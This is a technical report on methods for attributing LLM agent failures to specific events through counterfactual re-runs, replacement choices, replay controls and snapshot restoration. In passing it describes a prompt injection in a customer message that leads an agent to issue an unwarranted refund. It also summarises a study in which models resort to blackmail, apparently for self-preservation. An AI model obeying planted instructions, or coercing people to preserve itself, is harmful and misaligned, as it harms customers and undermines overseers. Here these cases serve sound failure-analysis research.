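# Counterfactual attribution of agent events: interventions, Shapley contributions and confidence intervals

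## Agent runs, events and the question of which event mattered

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by choosing one action after another. It reads a request, looks something up, calls a tool such as a payment system, reads the result, and continues until it declares the task finished. Some runs end badly, as when the agent refunds a customer who had no claim or edits the wrong file. The developer then has a complete log of the run and wants to know which step to fix. Counterfactual attribution tries to answer this by going back to a point in the run, changing what happened there, letting the agent continue, and comparing the new outcome with the old one.

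The methods that do all of this for language-model agents, with error bars, date from 2026. Much of the statistics they use is older, especially the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

### The record of a run

A trajectory is the full ordered record of one run, with its outcome. In *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a survey of the resources agents use and what they achieve with them, Liu and Li (2026) write a trajectory as τ = (e₁, …, eₙ), where each e is an event. Their event types are thinking, calling a tool, writing, observing a result and communicating. For attribution, an event is any step that an experimenter could replace with something else, whether the agent produced it (a decision, a tool call, a message) or the environment did (an observation). The analyst chooses how finely to divide the record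 into events. In *ReplayRCA*, the failed runs that Canale and Soulis (2026) collected from a simulated retailer's back office average 66 steps, and the longest has 152.

At each step, the agent's state consists of its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the history so far. Its policy, the rule for choosing the next action, is a language model that samples at random, so the same state can lead to different actions. A recorded run is therefore one sample from many possible runs, and the randomness can change whether a run succeeds. Canale and Soulis took 62 failures on tasks that the agent had failed repeatedly, went back to a random step in each, had the agent repeat its original action there, and let it continue. The agent succeeded in 27.7% of these continuations, although nobody had corrected anything.

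### Scoring a run, and the basic difference

To compare outcomes, we give each finished run τ a score, its utility U(τ), from 0 to 1, where 1 means full success. Liu and Li let the score cover the goal, partial progress, respected constraints and output quality, but it is clearest when a run either passes or fails. In the retailer's back office, a program compares the final records (refunds to the cent, cancellations, stock movements, required e-mails) with the correct ones and returns 1 or 0. Where no such check exists, a second language model can grade the run. Shah (2026) advises against this in *Causal Agent Replay* for any result one needs to trust, because the grader adds its own noise.

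Utility belongs to the run as a whole. To get from there to a number for a single event, Liu and Li define the event's local contribution:

ΔU(e) = U(τ) − U(τ[e→∅])

ΔU is the utility of the run as it happened minus the utility of the same run with e replaced by a neutral baseline. If the difference is near zero, the run would have ended about as well without e. The paper's example is a hypothetical coding agent that produces a long piece of reasoning early on and later makes a short corrective edit to a file. The reasoning uses far more output but has ΔU ≈ 0, while the edit has ΔU ≈ 1 because the task fails without it. These values are schematic, but they illustrate that the effort an agent spends on an event may have no relation to how much the event contributes.

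The symbol ∅ in the formula is a placeholder, and the survey allows deleting, replacing or neutralising the event, which can give different answers. The agent also samples at random, so the second term has no single value and has to mean an expected utility, which takes repeated re-runs to estimate.

### A wrong refund

This report uses one example throughout. A customer asks an online shop for a refund on an order that does not qualify. The support agent looks up the order and misreads it (event A), then does not check the refund policy (event B). After the refund goes out, the agent writes a polite reply confirming it (event C). Either a correct reading or a policy check would have stopped the payment, so the failure required both errors. The reply did not contribute to the failure. The call that issues the refund follows automatically from A and B, so it is not a separate event in this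 example.

If the agent makes decision A again from the same point, it has a 0.3 probability of getting A wrong. The same is true of decision B, and the two outcomes are independent.

Two errors are enough to make attribution difficult. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems, that most existing attribution methods assume a single cause with a single effect. The refund case has no single cause, so a method that must name one has no good grounds for choosing between A and B.

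### Why the transcript does not settle it

The refund call is the most conspicuous line in this log. Shah discusses a similar case, in which the customer's message contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and pay in full. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Shah considers it a category error to blame the step that issued the money, because that step only carries out a decision made one step earlier. A developer who changes the payment call has not fixed the actual weakness, which is that the agent obeys text inside a customer's message.

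*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) reduces the problem to a chain of four steps. A retrieval returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a later tool call copies that value nine times out of ten. The outcome depends half on the retrieval directly and half on the tool call. The other two steps are not connected to anything. Half of the retrieval's influence therefore passes through the tool call, which is the step closest to the outcome in the log. Mahale does not consider it simply a mistake to name the tool call as the event that mattered, since the outcome became fixed there. But the difference in outcome came from the retrieval, so an analyst has to state whether the attribution is about where the outcome was fixed or where the difference originated.

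Delay makes the cause of a failure harder to find. Qi and colleagues point out that an error often surfaces only after other steps have built on it. The log shows which events accompanied the failure. Suppose the shop had logged thousands of runs on this same request. The misreading would appear in 30% of them, and only 30% of those would end in a wrong refund, since the agent usually checks the policy. The confirming reply would appear in every run with a wrong refund and in no other. Judged by correlation alone, the harmless reply would look like the most likely cause.

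A good reader can do better than counting, and language models have become much better readers. Shah still quotes a best accuracy of about 14% for naming the exact step on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs in which annotators marked the earliest decisive error. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on the same task, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. They named the right step in 43 to 52% of the short runs, which average nine steps, and in 25 to 39% of the long ones, which average 29. (The percentages for the long runs are all multiples of 1/28, so the best and worst of these models probably differ by four transcripts.) *CatchBench* (2026) reports 45 to 50% for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on its own selection of failures. The 14% figure is therefore out of date, but current models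 still miss the marked step about half the time or more.

Even a perfect score at picking the labelled step would leave two doubts. The first is whether the labels are right, since they record a judgement about which step was decisive. Canale and Soulis ranked 13 models by how often they picked the step that most other models picked, and again by how much their proposed corrections raised the agent's success rate when the run was continued from the corrected step. The two rankings correlate at only 0.43, though the label here was a majority vote among models, so the figure does not carry over directly to human annotators. The second doubt is whether a decisive step exists at all. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that re-running could verify one in only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, a benchmark of agents that deal with users through tools.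 Across benchmarks, the share ranges from 0 to 87.4%. Where it is low, the labelled step is nearly always the one at which the agent gave up.

The other doubt is whether a correct answer came from any checking. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined a benchmark whose builders had planted one error in each run. For two of its agent systems, a simple word-frequency classifier found the planted error in 95 to 100% of runs, even though it looked at each step in isolation and so could not have compared it with the rest of the run. On one of the two systems, models trained on the benchmark's labels also scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning text after the error. Judges that had not been trained on the labels lost at most 9 points under the same change. They seem to be reading for content, but they had scored only 56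 to 59% before the change.

### Progress scores, tracing and intervention

Some kinds of evidence fall between reading a log and re-running it. Liu and Li rank them by causal strength. The weakest are progress scores, or proxies, which measure whether a step completed a subgoal, whether an automatic check passed, or whether a trained model predicts a better final result after the step. These scores take little compute and cover every step. They can mislead in the same way as the polite reply, because a step can coincide with progress without causing it.

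Information tracing links a claim in the agent's answer to the tool call that supplied it, or follows a piece of untrusted text through the agent's memory into a later action. This shows that the later step used the earlier one, but not whether the outcome would have changed without it, since the agent might have found the same fact elsewhere. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) tests this gap in agents that search for documents. It deletes one of the ten documents the agent received at a search step, replays the run from there, and repeats this for every document at every search step. Its main finding is that a document's usefulness as judged on its own does not predict its causal usefulness in the run.

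Intervention ranks highest in the ordering. It means changing the event, executing the rest of the run and observing the outcome. The categories are less distinct than the ordering suggests. The survey's proxies include a training method that samples alternative actions partway through a run and continues each one to its end, which is effectively an intervention used for training rather than attribution. The ordering is still right on the main point, that only re-execution observes the outcome under the alternative. Re-execution is also the one kind of evidence that may be unavailable. In the record format that Liu and Li propose, the field for ΔU stays empty whenever nobody can replay the run.

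### The do-operation

Shah and Mahale both draw on structural causal models to state exactly what an intervention changes. Such a model has variables, a mechanism that computes each variable from earlier ones, and random noise that enters the mechanisms. For an agent, the action at step k is a variable aₖ. Its mechanism is the policy, which takes the current state and a noise term uₖ that represents the randomness in sampling. The environment supplies the mechanism for each observation, and the scoring rule supplies the one for the outcome.

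An intervention, written do(aₖ := a′), replaces the mechanism for aₖ with the value a′ and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. The policy and the environment then generate the later steps from the altered history.

Intervening to set the agent's action to a′ differs from selecting logged runs in which the agent happened to choose a′, because those runs also differ in whatever led the agent to choose it. In the refund log, for example, the runs without a confirming reply contain no wrong refunds, because the agent only confirms refunds that it has made. But forcing a different reply with do(C := something curt) doesn't prevent the wrong refund, because the money has already gone out. Mahale adds that an effect in this setting is always a contrast with the factual run, the one that took place. The question is what event A did in this failure, which can differ from what misreadings do on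 average.

### Which way the signs point

In a failed run U(τ) is 0, so ΔU cannot be positive, and the events most to blame receive the most negative numbers. This is awkward when studying failure, so Shah follows the usual practice of measuring the probability of a bad outcome instead. Let S be the set of events kept at their factual values while the agent redraws the others, and let v(S) be the probability that the run then fails. For a pass-or-fail outcome, v is 1 minus the expected utility. An event with a positive contribution helped to cause the failure.

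With all three events kept, the wrong refund is certain, so v = 1. If the agent redraws only A, it misreads the order again 30% of the time, so v = 0.3. Keeping the factual A when B and C are also kept therefore raises the probability of failure by 0.7, or in terms of utility, ΔU(A) = −0.7. Redrawing C changes nothing, so its contribution is 0. If the agent redraws all three, both errors have to recur by chance, so v = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A, B and C must together account for the difference in failure probability, 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

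## What to put in place of an event

We calculated the contributions in the refund case by having the agent decide again at each event under test. If we had supplied the correct reading of the order instead, the misreading's contribution would have been 1 rather than 0.7, because the wrong refund could not have gone out. Both numbers are correct, but the first compares the misreading with a correct reading, and the second compares it with whatever the agent does when it decides again.

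Shah's software offers five operations: drawing the agent's action afresh, forcing a particular action, replacing an observation, editing the history, and handing the rest of the run to a different model. Other methods delete the event or put a neutral placeholder there. For event A, the misread order, the seven choices look like this:

| Replacement | What the run contains instead | Question |
|---|---|---|
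| Deletion | The order record, with no reading of it | Does the run need this step at all? |
| Neutral placeholder | "Order read, continuing" | Does the content of the step matter? |
| Corrected action | The right reading | Would getting this step right have saved the run? |
| Fresh draw | Whatever the agent makes of the order this time | Would a second attempt at this step have saved the run? |
| Altered observation | A reading of a clearer order record | Did the failure depend on what the tool returned? |
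| Edited history | A reading made without the customer's claim to be eligible | Did the agent rely on that claim? |
| Different model | Another model's reading, and its later steps too | Could another agent have saved the run from here? |

### Deletion and neutral placeholders

Deletion is the most literal version of "without this event". Agent-Omit, one of the systems in Liu and Li's survey, removes a thought or an observation and compares task results and token use, which is a sensible way to find text that an agent can do without. Deletion works less well for assigning blame. If we delete the misreading from the refund log, the agent has the raw order record but no interpretation of it. It may read the record properly at the next step, or it may carry on without reading it. Either way, we learn the effect of having no reading, but not what was wrong with the original one.

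*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this problem for teams of agents that send each other messages. If later agents read a message word for word and an experimenter replaces it with an empty one, the distribution of what those agents read shifts by at least 1 − π(∅), where π(∅) is the probability that the sender would have sent an empty message itself. The shift is measured as total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. If the sender almost never sends empty messages, the shift is close to the maximum of 1. The later agents then react to a history that they almost never meet in use, and they may fail for that reason alone.

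Extra re-runs do not fix this error, because they reduce noise and the error is a bias. Chen and colleagues also show that the bias is the same for every message the agent could have sent at a given step, so deletion still ranks those messages correctly. But the bias differs from step to step, so deletion can misrank the steps themselves, which failure attribution has to compare.

A placeholder keeps the log in its usual form, and π(∅) is larger if the agent sometimes writes that text on its own. But it is hard to find a placeholder that carries no information. For example, "Order read, continuing" implies that reading the order turned up no problem, which makes the agent more likely to issue the refund.

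### Deciding again and deciding correctly

A fresh draw comes from the agent itself, so it avoids unfamiliar histories, but the agent may do the same thing again. Suppose an agent makes the wrong decision 90% of the time at some step, and that the wrong decision always leads to failure and the right one never does. Redrawing a wrong decision lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.9, an effect of 0.1, while replacing it with the right one lowers the probability to 0, an effect of 1.0.

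More generally, let r be the probability that a redraw repeats the factual decision. Let f be the probability of failure after that decision, and g the average probability of failure after the other decisions the agent might draw. The redraw then lowers the probability of failure by

f − [r·f + (1 − r)·g] = (1 − r)(f − g)

Here f − g is how much the decision mattered, and 1 − r is how often the agent would have decided differently. A redraw multiplies the two, so it estimates whether a second attempt would have helped. An error the agent makes every time therefore gets an effect of zero, however much damage it does. This is a serious problem for debugging, since systematic errors are usually the ones most worth fixing.

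Substituting the corrected action has the opposite weakness, because it estimates the benefit of a perfect fix even where the agent would never find that fix by itself. The right action also has to come from a human expert who marks the safe choice or from a stronger model.

### Redraws that differ in meaning

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, remove the factor 1 − r by discarding redraws that repeat the original. They study sentences in a language model's written reasoning, but the procedure can also be applied to an agent's tool calls. For each sentence, they keep everything before it and generate 100 continuations with the sentence in place. They generate another 100 in which the model writes a new sentence at that point, and keep only those whose new sentence differs in meaning. Two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is below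 the median for all pairs of sentences in the dataset, about 0.8. The importance of the sentence is the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

In the 90% example, this filter would leave about 10 of the 100 redraws, and those 10 would show the full effect of 1.0. The alternatives still come from the agent, so no expert is needed. However, most of the re-runs are wasted, and if an agent repeats itself 99% of the time, about one of the 100 redraws would remain.

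Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 attempts by a 14-billion-parameter model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten mathematics problems. Sentences that set out a plan or went back on an earlier step scored higher than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, ranks calculations highest. In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It is heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence, where it proposes converting the number to decimal first, which leads to 19. The older method misses the importance of that sentence because the calculation that yields 19 comes later.

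The measure needs two changes before we use it on failures. KL divergence has no sign, so a sentence that rescued the run can get the same score as one that ruined it. A difference in failure probability is more useful. "Check the policy" and "skip the policy check" can also have similar embeddings, so for a tool call the analyst can compare the function and its arguments directly.

Even when a redrawn sentence has a different meaning, the model may return to the original idea later in the run. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Thought Branches*, using a test scenario where models resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. They removed a sentence, let the model continue, removed the sentence's content each time it came back, and counted the removals needed before it stopped reappearing. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after roughly one to four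 removals, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Plans were harder to remove and had larger effects.

The second measurement uses only continuations in which the content never returns, so it has the same selection problem as the refund log. Runs in which the model never again writes a plan for blackmail will contain less blackmail, whatever effect the removed sentence had. The near-zero result for self-preservation is more convincing, because this kind of selection would be more likely to inflate an effect than to hide it.

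### Several alternatives under one history

C3, the method in *The Trace Is the State*, gets more out of fresh draws by comparing them with each other. It keeps everything before a chosen message, samples several alternative messages from the same policy, and runs each one to the end one or more times. If Q̂ⱼ is the mean reward after alternative j, the credit for that alternative is

Âⱼ = Q̂ⱼ − (mean reward after the other alternatives)

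In the 90% example, this gives the right decision an average credit of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and the wrong one 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. The −0.1 is the redraw effect expressed in utility, and the gap of 1.0 between the two credits is the effect of the correction. One set of re-runs can therefore estimate both effects if the draws include the right decision. With four draws, the chance of that is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34.

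In the current C3 paper, Chen and colleagues execute every alternative. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for dividing credit, instead describes C3 as putting in a default message and generally letting a model approximate the rest. Chen and colleagues tested C3 on a team where one agent plans and another solves a mathematics problem, ranking alternative plans using four continuations each. The ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 fresh continuations, close to the 0.73 correlation between two such references. A model trained to predict the value of a plan from the same data reached 0.29. Training with C3's credits raised accuracy on a mathematics test to 82.8%, against 74.5% for the better of two comparison methods.

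These figures come from a team of two agents. Chen and colleagues split the continuations in half and ranked the alternatives separately on each half. The two rankings correlated at 0.64 for the first message in the two-agent team, but at only 0.01 for the first message in a chain of ten. The noise about doubled, but the correlation fell mainly because the alternatives hardly differed in value. If all the alternatives drawn are about equally good or equally bad, re-running them cannot show what a very different message would have done.

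### Changing what the agent sees, or the agent itself

An observation comes from the environment, so the agent's policy cannot redraw it. In a deterministic system such as Canale and Soulis's back office, the same call in the same state returns the same text, so the experimenter has to choose the altered value. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a program that sits between the agent and its tools and changes a tool's response before the agent sees it. The faults it introduces concern tool execution, data quality or security. The average pass rate across five agent configurations was 86 to 100% for tool-execution faults, depending on the fault, and 42 to 52% for data-quality faults. The agents seem to cope better with a tool that visibly breaks than with one that returns bad data.

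Altering an observation lets us estimate how much the outcome depends on what the tool returned. The estimate can be misleading when the altered observation contradicts the rest of the environment. For example, if the altered lookup returns a false purchase date but the database still has the true one, a second lookup exposes the conflict, and the run then measures how the agent handles contradictions.

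Shah's planted instruction is well suited to an edited history. The analyst can remove the instruction from the customer's message and see whether the agent still decides on the refund. The timing of the edit matters. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked out reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then added this reasoning, one sentence at a time, to a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they added, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Similarly, removing the planted instruction after the agent has already reasoned towards a refund might have little effect, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the instruction was harmless.

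An agent may treat text that an experimenter writes into its history as out of place. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into reasoning that led to blackmail. The rate of blackmail changed very little when the sentences were written by hand, taken from other models or taken from the same model in another context. Sentences that the model itself produced at that point, and that the experimenters selected for the same meaning, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The immediate reactions differed less, with the model changing its plan after 64.7% of the handwritten sentences and 67.4% of its own. Differences in wording could also explain part of the gap in outcomes. Still, a handwritten correction that has no effect is weak evidence that the original event was unimportant.

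An analyst can hand the run to a different model to estimate whether another agent could have rescued it from that point. This also changes all the later decisions, so the result doesn't measure the effect of a single event. In the refund case, a model that never errs would prevent the wrong refund whether it took over at A or at B. To test a single event, the analyst can let the other model supply one action and then return control to the original agent, which amounts to substituting a corrected action.

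### AgenTracer: corrections from a model that knows the answer

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses corrected actions to label failed runs of multi-agent systems. It defines the decisive error as the earliest step at which replacing the agent's action with one from an oracle, an ideal source of perfect actions, turns failure into success. (The printed formula swaps success and failure, but the text and the algorithm are clear.) In practice the oracle is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which reads the failed run, the error messages and the correct solution. It proposes one small correction at the first step, and the system re-runs everything after it. If the run still fails, the procedure tries the next step, and so on until a run succeeds.

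In the refund case, this search would select A. Correcting B would also have prevented the failure, but the search stops before testing B, so the label doesn't show that the failure needed both errors. A model that knows the solution can also improve a step that had nothing wrong with it. For example, it might add a reminder to check the refund policy at an early step, and the search would then select that harmless step as the cause. Zhang and colleagues ask for corrections that do not reveal the complete solution, which reduces this risk but cannot eliminate it.

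They also corrupt one step of a successful run and, if the run then fails, label that step as the decisive one. This shows that the corruption was enough to break the run, but not what breaks runs in ordinary use. The two procedures produced more than 2,000 labelled failures, on which Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to identify the decisive step from the log alone. When also given the task's correct answer, the model identified the marked step in 42.9% of the automatically built runs in Who&When and 20.7% of the handcrafted ones. Those were the best results in their 2025 comparison, but the newer general-purpose models that Zheng and colleagues tested do better.

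### CausalFlow: three attempts at every step

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, give the correcting model several tries at each step. The model sees the earlier steps, the step in question, the error messages and the correct answer, which the prompt tells it not to use directly. It then writes up to K = 3 lightly edited versions of the step. For each version, the system works out the rest of the run and checks the result. The Causal Responsibility Score of step sᵢ is

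CRS(sᵢ) = max over k = 1, …, K of 𝟙[the run succeeds with version k of sᵢ]

where 𝟙 is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A single success in three tries is therefore enough for a score of 1, and the algorithm stops trying once it has one. Bonagiri and colleagues count a failed run as repaired if they find a successful correction for it. By this standard they repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. They compare the method with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer over several rounds, and Self-Reflection, in which it diagnoses its error once and answers again.

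| Benchmark | Rest of the run | CausalFlow repairs | Self-Refine | Self-Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Predicted | 173 of 330 (52.4%) | 2.9% | 21.3% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | Executed | 201 of 488 (41.2%) | 80.3% | 56.4% |
| SealQA Hard (web research) | Predicted | 32 of 146 (21.9%) | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| MedBrowseComp (medical research) | Predicted | 149 of 335 (44.5%) | 3.8% | 6.7% |

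The second column matters most for attribution. The system executed the corrected run only on MBPP, where it ran the program against its tests. On the other three benchmarks, a language model predicted the outcome. (One appendix passage lists GSM8K as executed, but the main text and two other passages contradict it.) So 354 of the 555 repairs (64%) rest on predicted outcomes. On MBPP, both simpler methods repaired more failures than the system did, but they also changed more of the answer.

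Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs by hand on each of the two research benchmarks. On SealQA Hard they confirmed 20, rejected 2 and could not decide on 8. Precision was 90.9% without the undecided cases and would be 67% if they counted as errors. On MedBrowseComp the precision was 86.2%. When they withheld the correct answer from the correcting model, the share of successful proposals fell by 21 points on SealQA Hard and 6 on MedBrowseComp, hardly changed on GSM8K, and rose by 6 on MBPP. The prompts for Self-Refine and Self-Reflection do not contain the correct answer, so the comparison on the research benchmarks favours CausalFlow.

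Two of the other results are weaker than they look. CausalFlow needs the agent to write its work as separate, labelled steps, and this format lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 88.1% to 75.0%. The repairs only brought accuracy back to 88.1%, which the model also reaches by simply answering the question. On MBPP, the 523 passes and 488 failures add up to 1,011 runs, but the table gives a total of 947.

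### Why one success in three tries proves little

Suppose a step had nothing to do with the failure, but a re-run from there succeeds with probability p anyway, because the agent samples differently the second time. A score that takes the best of K independent tries flags this innocent step with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

For p = 0.2 and K = 3, the formula gives 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49, so in a run with eight such steps, the score would flag about four of them. At the 27.7% success rate that Canale and Soulis found for uncorrected re-runs, three tries would flag an innocent step 62% of the time. They also cite a lower rate from SymTrace, another replay method, in which unguided re-runs repaired 6.90% of failures. At that rate, three tries would still flag an innocent step 19% of the time. The formula applies most directly when the agent samples the rest of the run again. In CausalFlow, the wording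 of the correction and the model's prediction of the outcome can both add chance successes.

The problem seems to occur in CausalFlow's own results. In an additional test on 100 failed GSM8K runs, with five proposals per step, at least two proposals succeeded at 615 steps. On average, more than six steps per run would therefore count as responsible, whereas the main text reports only one or two such steps in most repaired runs. The paper also gives a precision for the score, defined as the share of flagged steps for which some proposal turns failure into success. A step is flagged under this same condition, so the precision should be 100%, but the reported values are 68 to 84%. The paper does not explain the difference. If the values come from a second round of tests, no proposal succeeded again at 16 to 32% of the flagged steps.

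AgenTracer has a similar weakness. Its algorithm re-runs each correction once and accepts the first success, so the chance of accepting a lucky success grows with the number of steps tested instead of the number of tries. If an irrelevant correction succeeds by luck 10% of the time, and ten steps unrelated to the failure come before the real error, the search stops too early with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

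The remedy is to average over re-runs instead of taking the maximum, and to subtract what the agent would have achieved anyway. Canale and Soulis do both. They put a diagnosing model's action a′ in place of the agent's action a at step t, let the agent continue k = 5 times, and do the same with the original action:

causal repair = (success rate after a′) − (success rate after a)

For an irrelevant step, both terms have the same expected value, so the difference is zero on average. The second term is a placebo. According to Canale and Soulis, none of the earlier replay methods they discuss, including CausalFlow and AgenTracer, reports one. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) mentions a comparable control in a system called AED, which retries the original action where it can. Canale and Soulis also discard free text from the replacement action so that the diagnosing model cannot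 use it to give the agent a plan. Under these rules, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points on average, and five of the 62 failures were not fixed by any of the models.

A successful correction does not prove that the original event was an error, even when a placebo has ruled out luck. If the agent looks up the customer's address and we replace that call with a lookup of the refund policy, the change may well prevent the wrong refund. The causal repair would be large and real, although there was nothing wrong with looking up the address.

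## Restoring the agent's state and running it again

To test event A in the refund case, the experimenter has to restore the agent to its state just before it misread the order. The customer's message, the order record and the payment system must all be as they were in the first run. If anything else has changed, the re-run measures the effect of that change along with the effect of replacing event A.

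### What a re-run needs

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) divides what the experimenter must restore into three parts. The history is the text the agent sees, including its instructions, earlier messages and tool results. The environment state is whatever the tools read and write, such as the shop's order table and payment ledger. The process state belongs to the running program and includes open connections and the positions of its random-number streams.

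The stream position, meaning how many random numbers a program has already read, is easy to overlook. A starting value, the seed, usually determines the whole sequence of random numbers. The program reads them in order, so the next number depends on both the seed and the stream position. Suppose the shop's test environment makes a tool call time out whenever the next number is below 0.05. If the original run had read 40 numbers before event A, an exact copy has to continue with the 41st. Restarting the program with the same seed would return it to the first number, and different calls would time out.

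### Three ways back to a step

A snapshot copies the state at a given step so that the experimenter can load it later. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, a training method for coding agents, define what a good one has to achieve. Any fixed sequence of actions must lead to the same distribution of results from the restored state as from the original. Snapshots are convenient for late steps, because nothing before the step has to run again, but loading one can fail without any warning. Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The software ignored the files and went on using the databases it held in memory. It raised no error, and they noticed only because they compared the restored contents with the original. (AppWorld has its own save function, which they did not test.)

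The second option is to start a fresh environment and repeat the recorded actions up to the chosen step, without calling the model. If the seed is the same, this also brings the random streams to the right position. But going back to step 60 means repeating 59 steps, and a single tool that returns a different result the second time can change everything after it. Min and colleagues used this method at 590 points in AppWorld runs to test the effect of replacing an agent's history with a summary. They verified that both arms of each comparison had repeated the same commands. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that this doesn't verify that the resulting states match, since the same commands can produce different states.

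The experimenter can also rebuild only the conversation, by giving the model the recorded messages and letting it continue. This is enough for written reasoning, where there is no environment to restore, and for tools that only look things up. It doesn't work once the agent has changed its environment. For example, if the messages show that the agent cancelled an order but the fresh database still lists it as open, the agent continues from a state that never occurred in the original run.

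All three methods work better if the environment is repeatable. Li and colleagues ran the correct solution to each programming task three times, with different seeds and test orders, and kept only the tasks whose tests gave the same results every time. This removed 6.8% of the tasks in one collection and 9.4% in the other. They also froze the versions of all software packages. But three runs catch only the least stable tests. A test suite that passes 90% of the time gives three identical results with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73, so the filter would usually keep it. Each run also started from the beginning, so the filter cannot detect a snapshot that restores the middle of a run incorrectly.

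### Identical snapshots that continue differently

Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured how often that happens in one environment, AgentCE-Bench, for which they wrote their own snapshot software. A fixed script that knew the right answers made every tool call, with no language model involved, and tried up to ten times for each item it had to fill in. The 24 states tested came from six subject areas, two task sizes, and two points in the run, one third and two thirds of the way through. The environment made tool calls fail at random, at a rate of 0.05 or 0.20.

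They then compared each continuation with the live run, which had carried on without interruption. The table shows for how many of the 24 states the continuation differed from the live run.

| Continuation | Failure rate 0.05 | Failure rate 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| New run from the start, same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded prefix re-executed, same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Snapshot loaded into a program with the same seed | 9 | 20 |
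| Snapshot loaded into a program without a fixed seed | 14 | 21 |
| Snapshot plus the position of the random stream | 0 | 0 |

The snapshots in the third row were byte-identical. Five copies of each agreed with one another in all 24 states at both failure rates, but they differed from the live run in 9 states at one rate and 20 at the other, because they had all started from the same wrong position in the random stream. Two unrelated sequences of tool failures would have differed in about 11 and 20 states, so restoring the seed without the position was hardly better than restoring neither. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the position, every difference disappeared.

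The final grade never changed in any condition, because the script retried until a call succeeded. Anyone who compared only the outcomes would have concluded that the replay was perfect. A language model might respond to a failed call by giving up or switching to another tool, which could change the outcome, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure this. They also tested only one environment and one piece of snapshot software, so we can't infer how common the fault is. Their result does show that copies can agree perfectly with each other and still be wrong, so the comparison has to include the live run or a re-executed prefix.

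### The same run or the same distribution

A wrong stream position matters when the analyst is asking about a single run, such as whether a particular customer's refund would have been stopped if the agent had read the order correctly. To answer that, every later step must use the same random draws as the original run. If the analyst wants to know how often the agent pays a wrong refund after reading the order correctly, new draws are fine as long as each result comes up with the right frequency.

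For the second question, an analyst could use any single copy in the third row of the table, because its tool calls still failed at the intended rate. But all five copies had exactly the same tool failures, so together they sample the environment's randomness only once. Treating them as five independent re-runs would make the confidence interval too narrow. Each re-run meant to sample a distribution therefore needs its own seed.

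### Common random numbers

There is a good reason to share randomness on purpose, which is that it makes comparisons more precise. If X and Y are the outcomes in two arms of an experiment, then

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2·Cov(X, Y)

When both arms receive the same random draws, they tend to succeed or fail together. Their outcomes then have positive covariance, which makes the difference between the arms less noisy. This is an old technique in computer simulation, called common random numbers.

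In the refund case, one arm keeps the misreading, and in the other the agent reads the order again. The agent then decides again in both arms whether to check the policy. The first arm fails with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, a difference of 0.21. With separate draws, the difference within one pair of runs has variance 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.292. With a shared draw at event B, the agent skips the policy check in both arms or in neither. The difference is then 1 with probability 0.21 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.21 × 0.79 = 0.166. To reach a standard error of 0.05, we need 117 pairs with separate draws or 67 with shared ones.

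Each of these pairs uses a new draw at B. If we reuse the draw from the recorded failure, the agent skips the check in every re-run, as it did in the recorded run. The effect of reading the order again is then 0.7, as we calculated earlier by keeping B at its factual value. Reusing the recorded draws therefore changes which quantity we are estimating, whereas sharing new draws reduces the number of re-runs we need to estimate an average.

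### Sharing draws between language models

A language model's sampling can also use common random numbers. In the Gumbel-max method, the program adds a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to each candidate token's score and picks the token with the highest total. This picks each token with exactly the probability that the model gave it. All the randomness is in the added numbers, which the program can store. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) generates altered versions of student essays by recording the numbers for one text and replaying them after changing the prompt.

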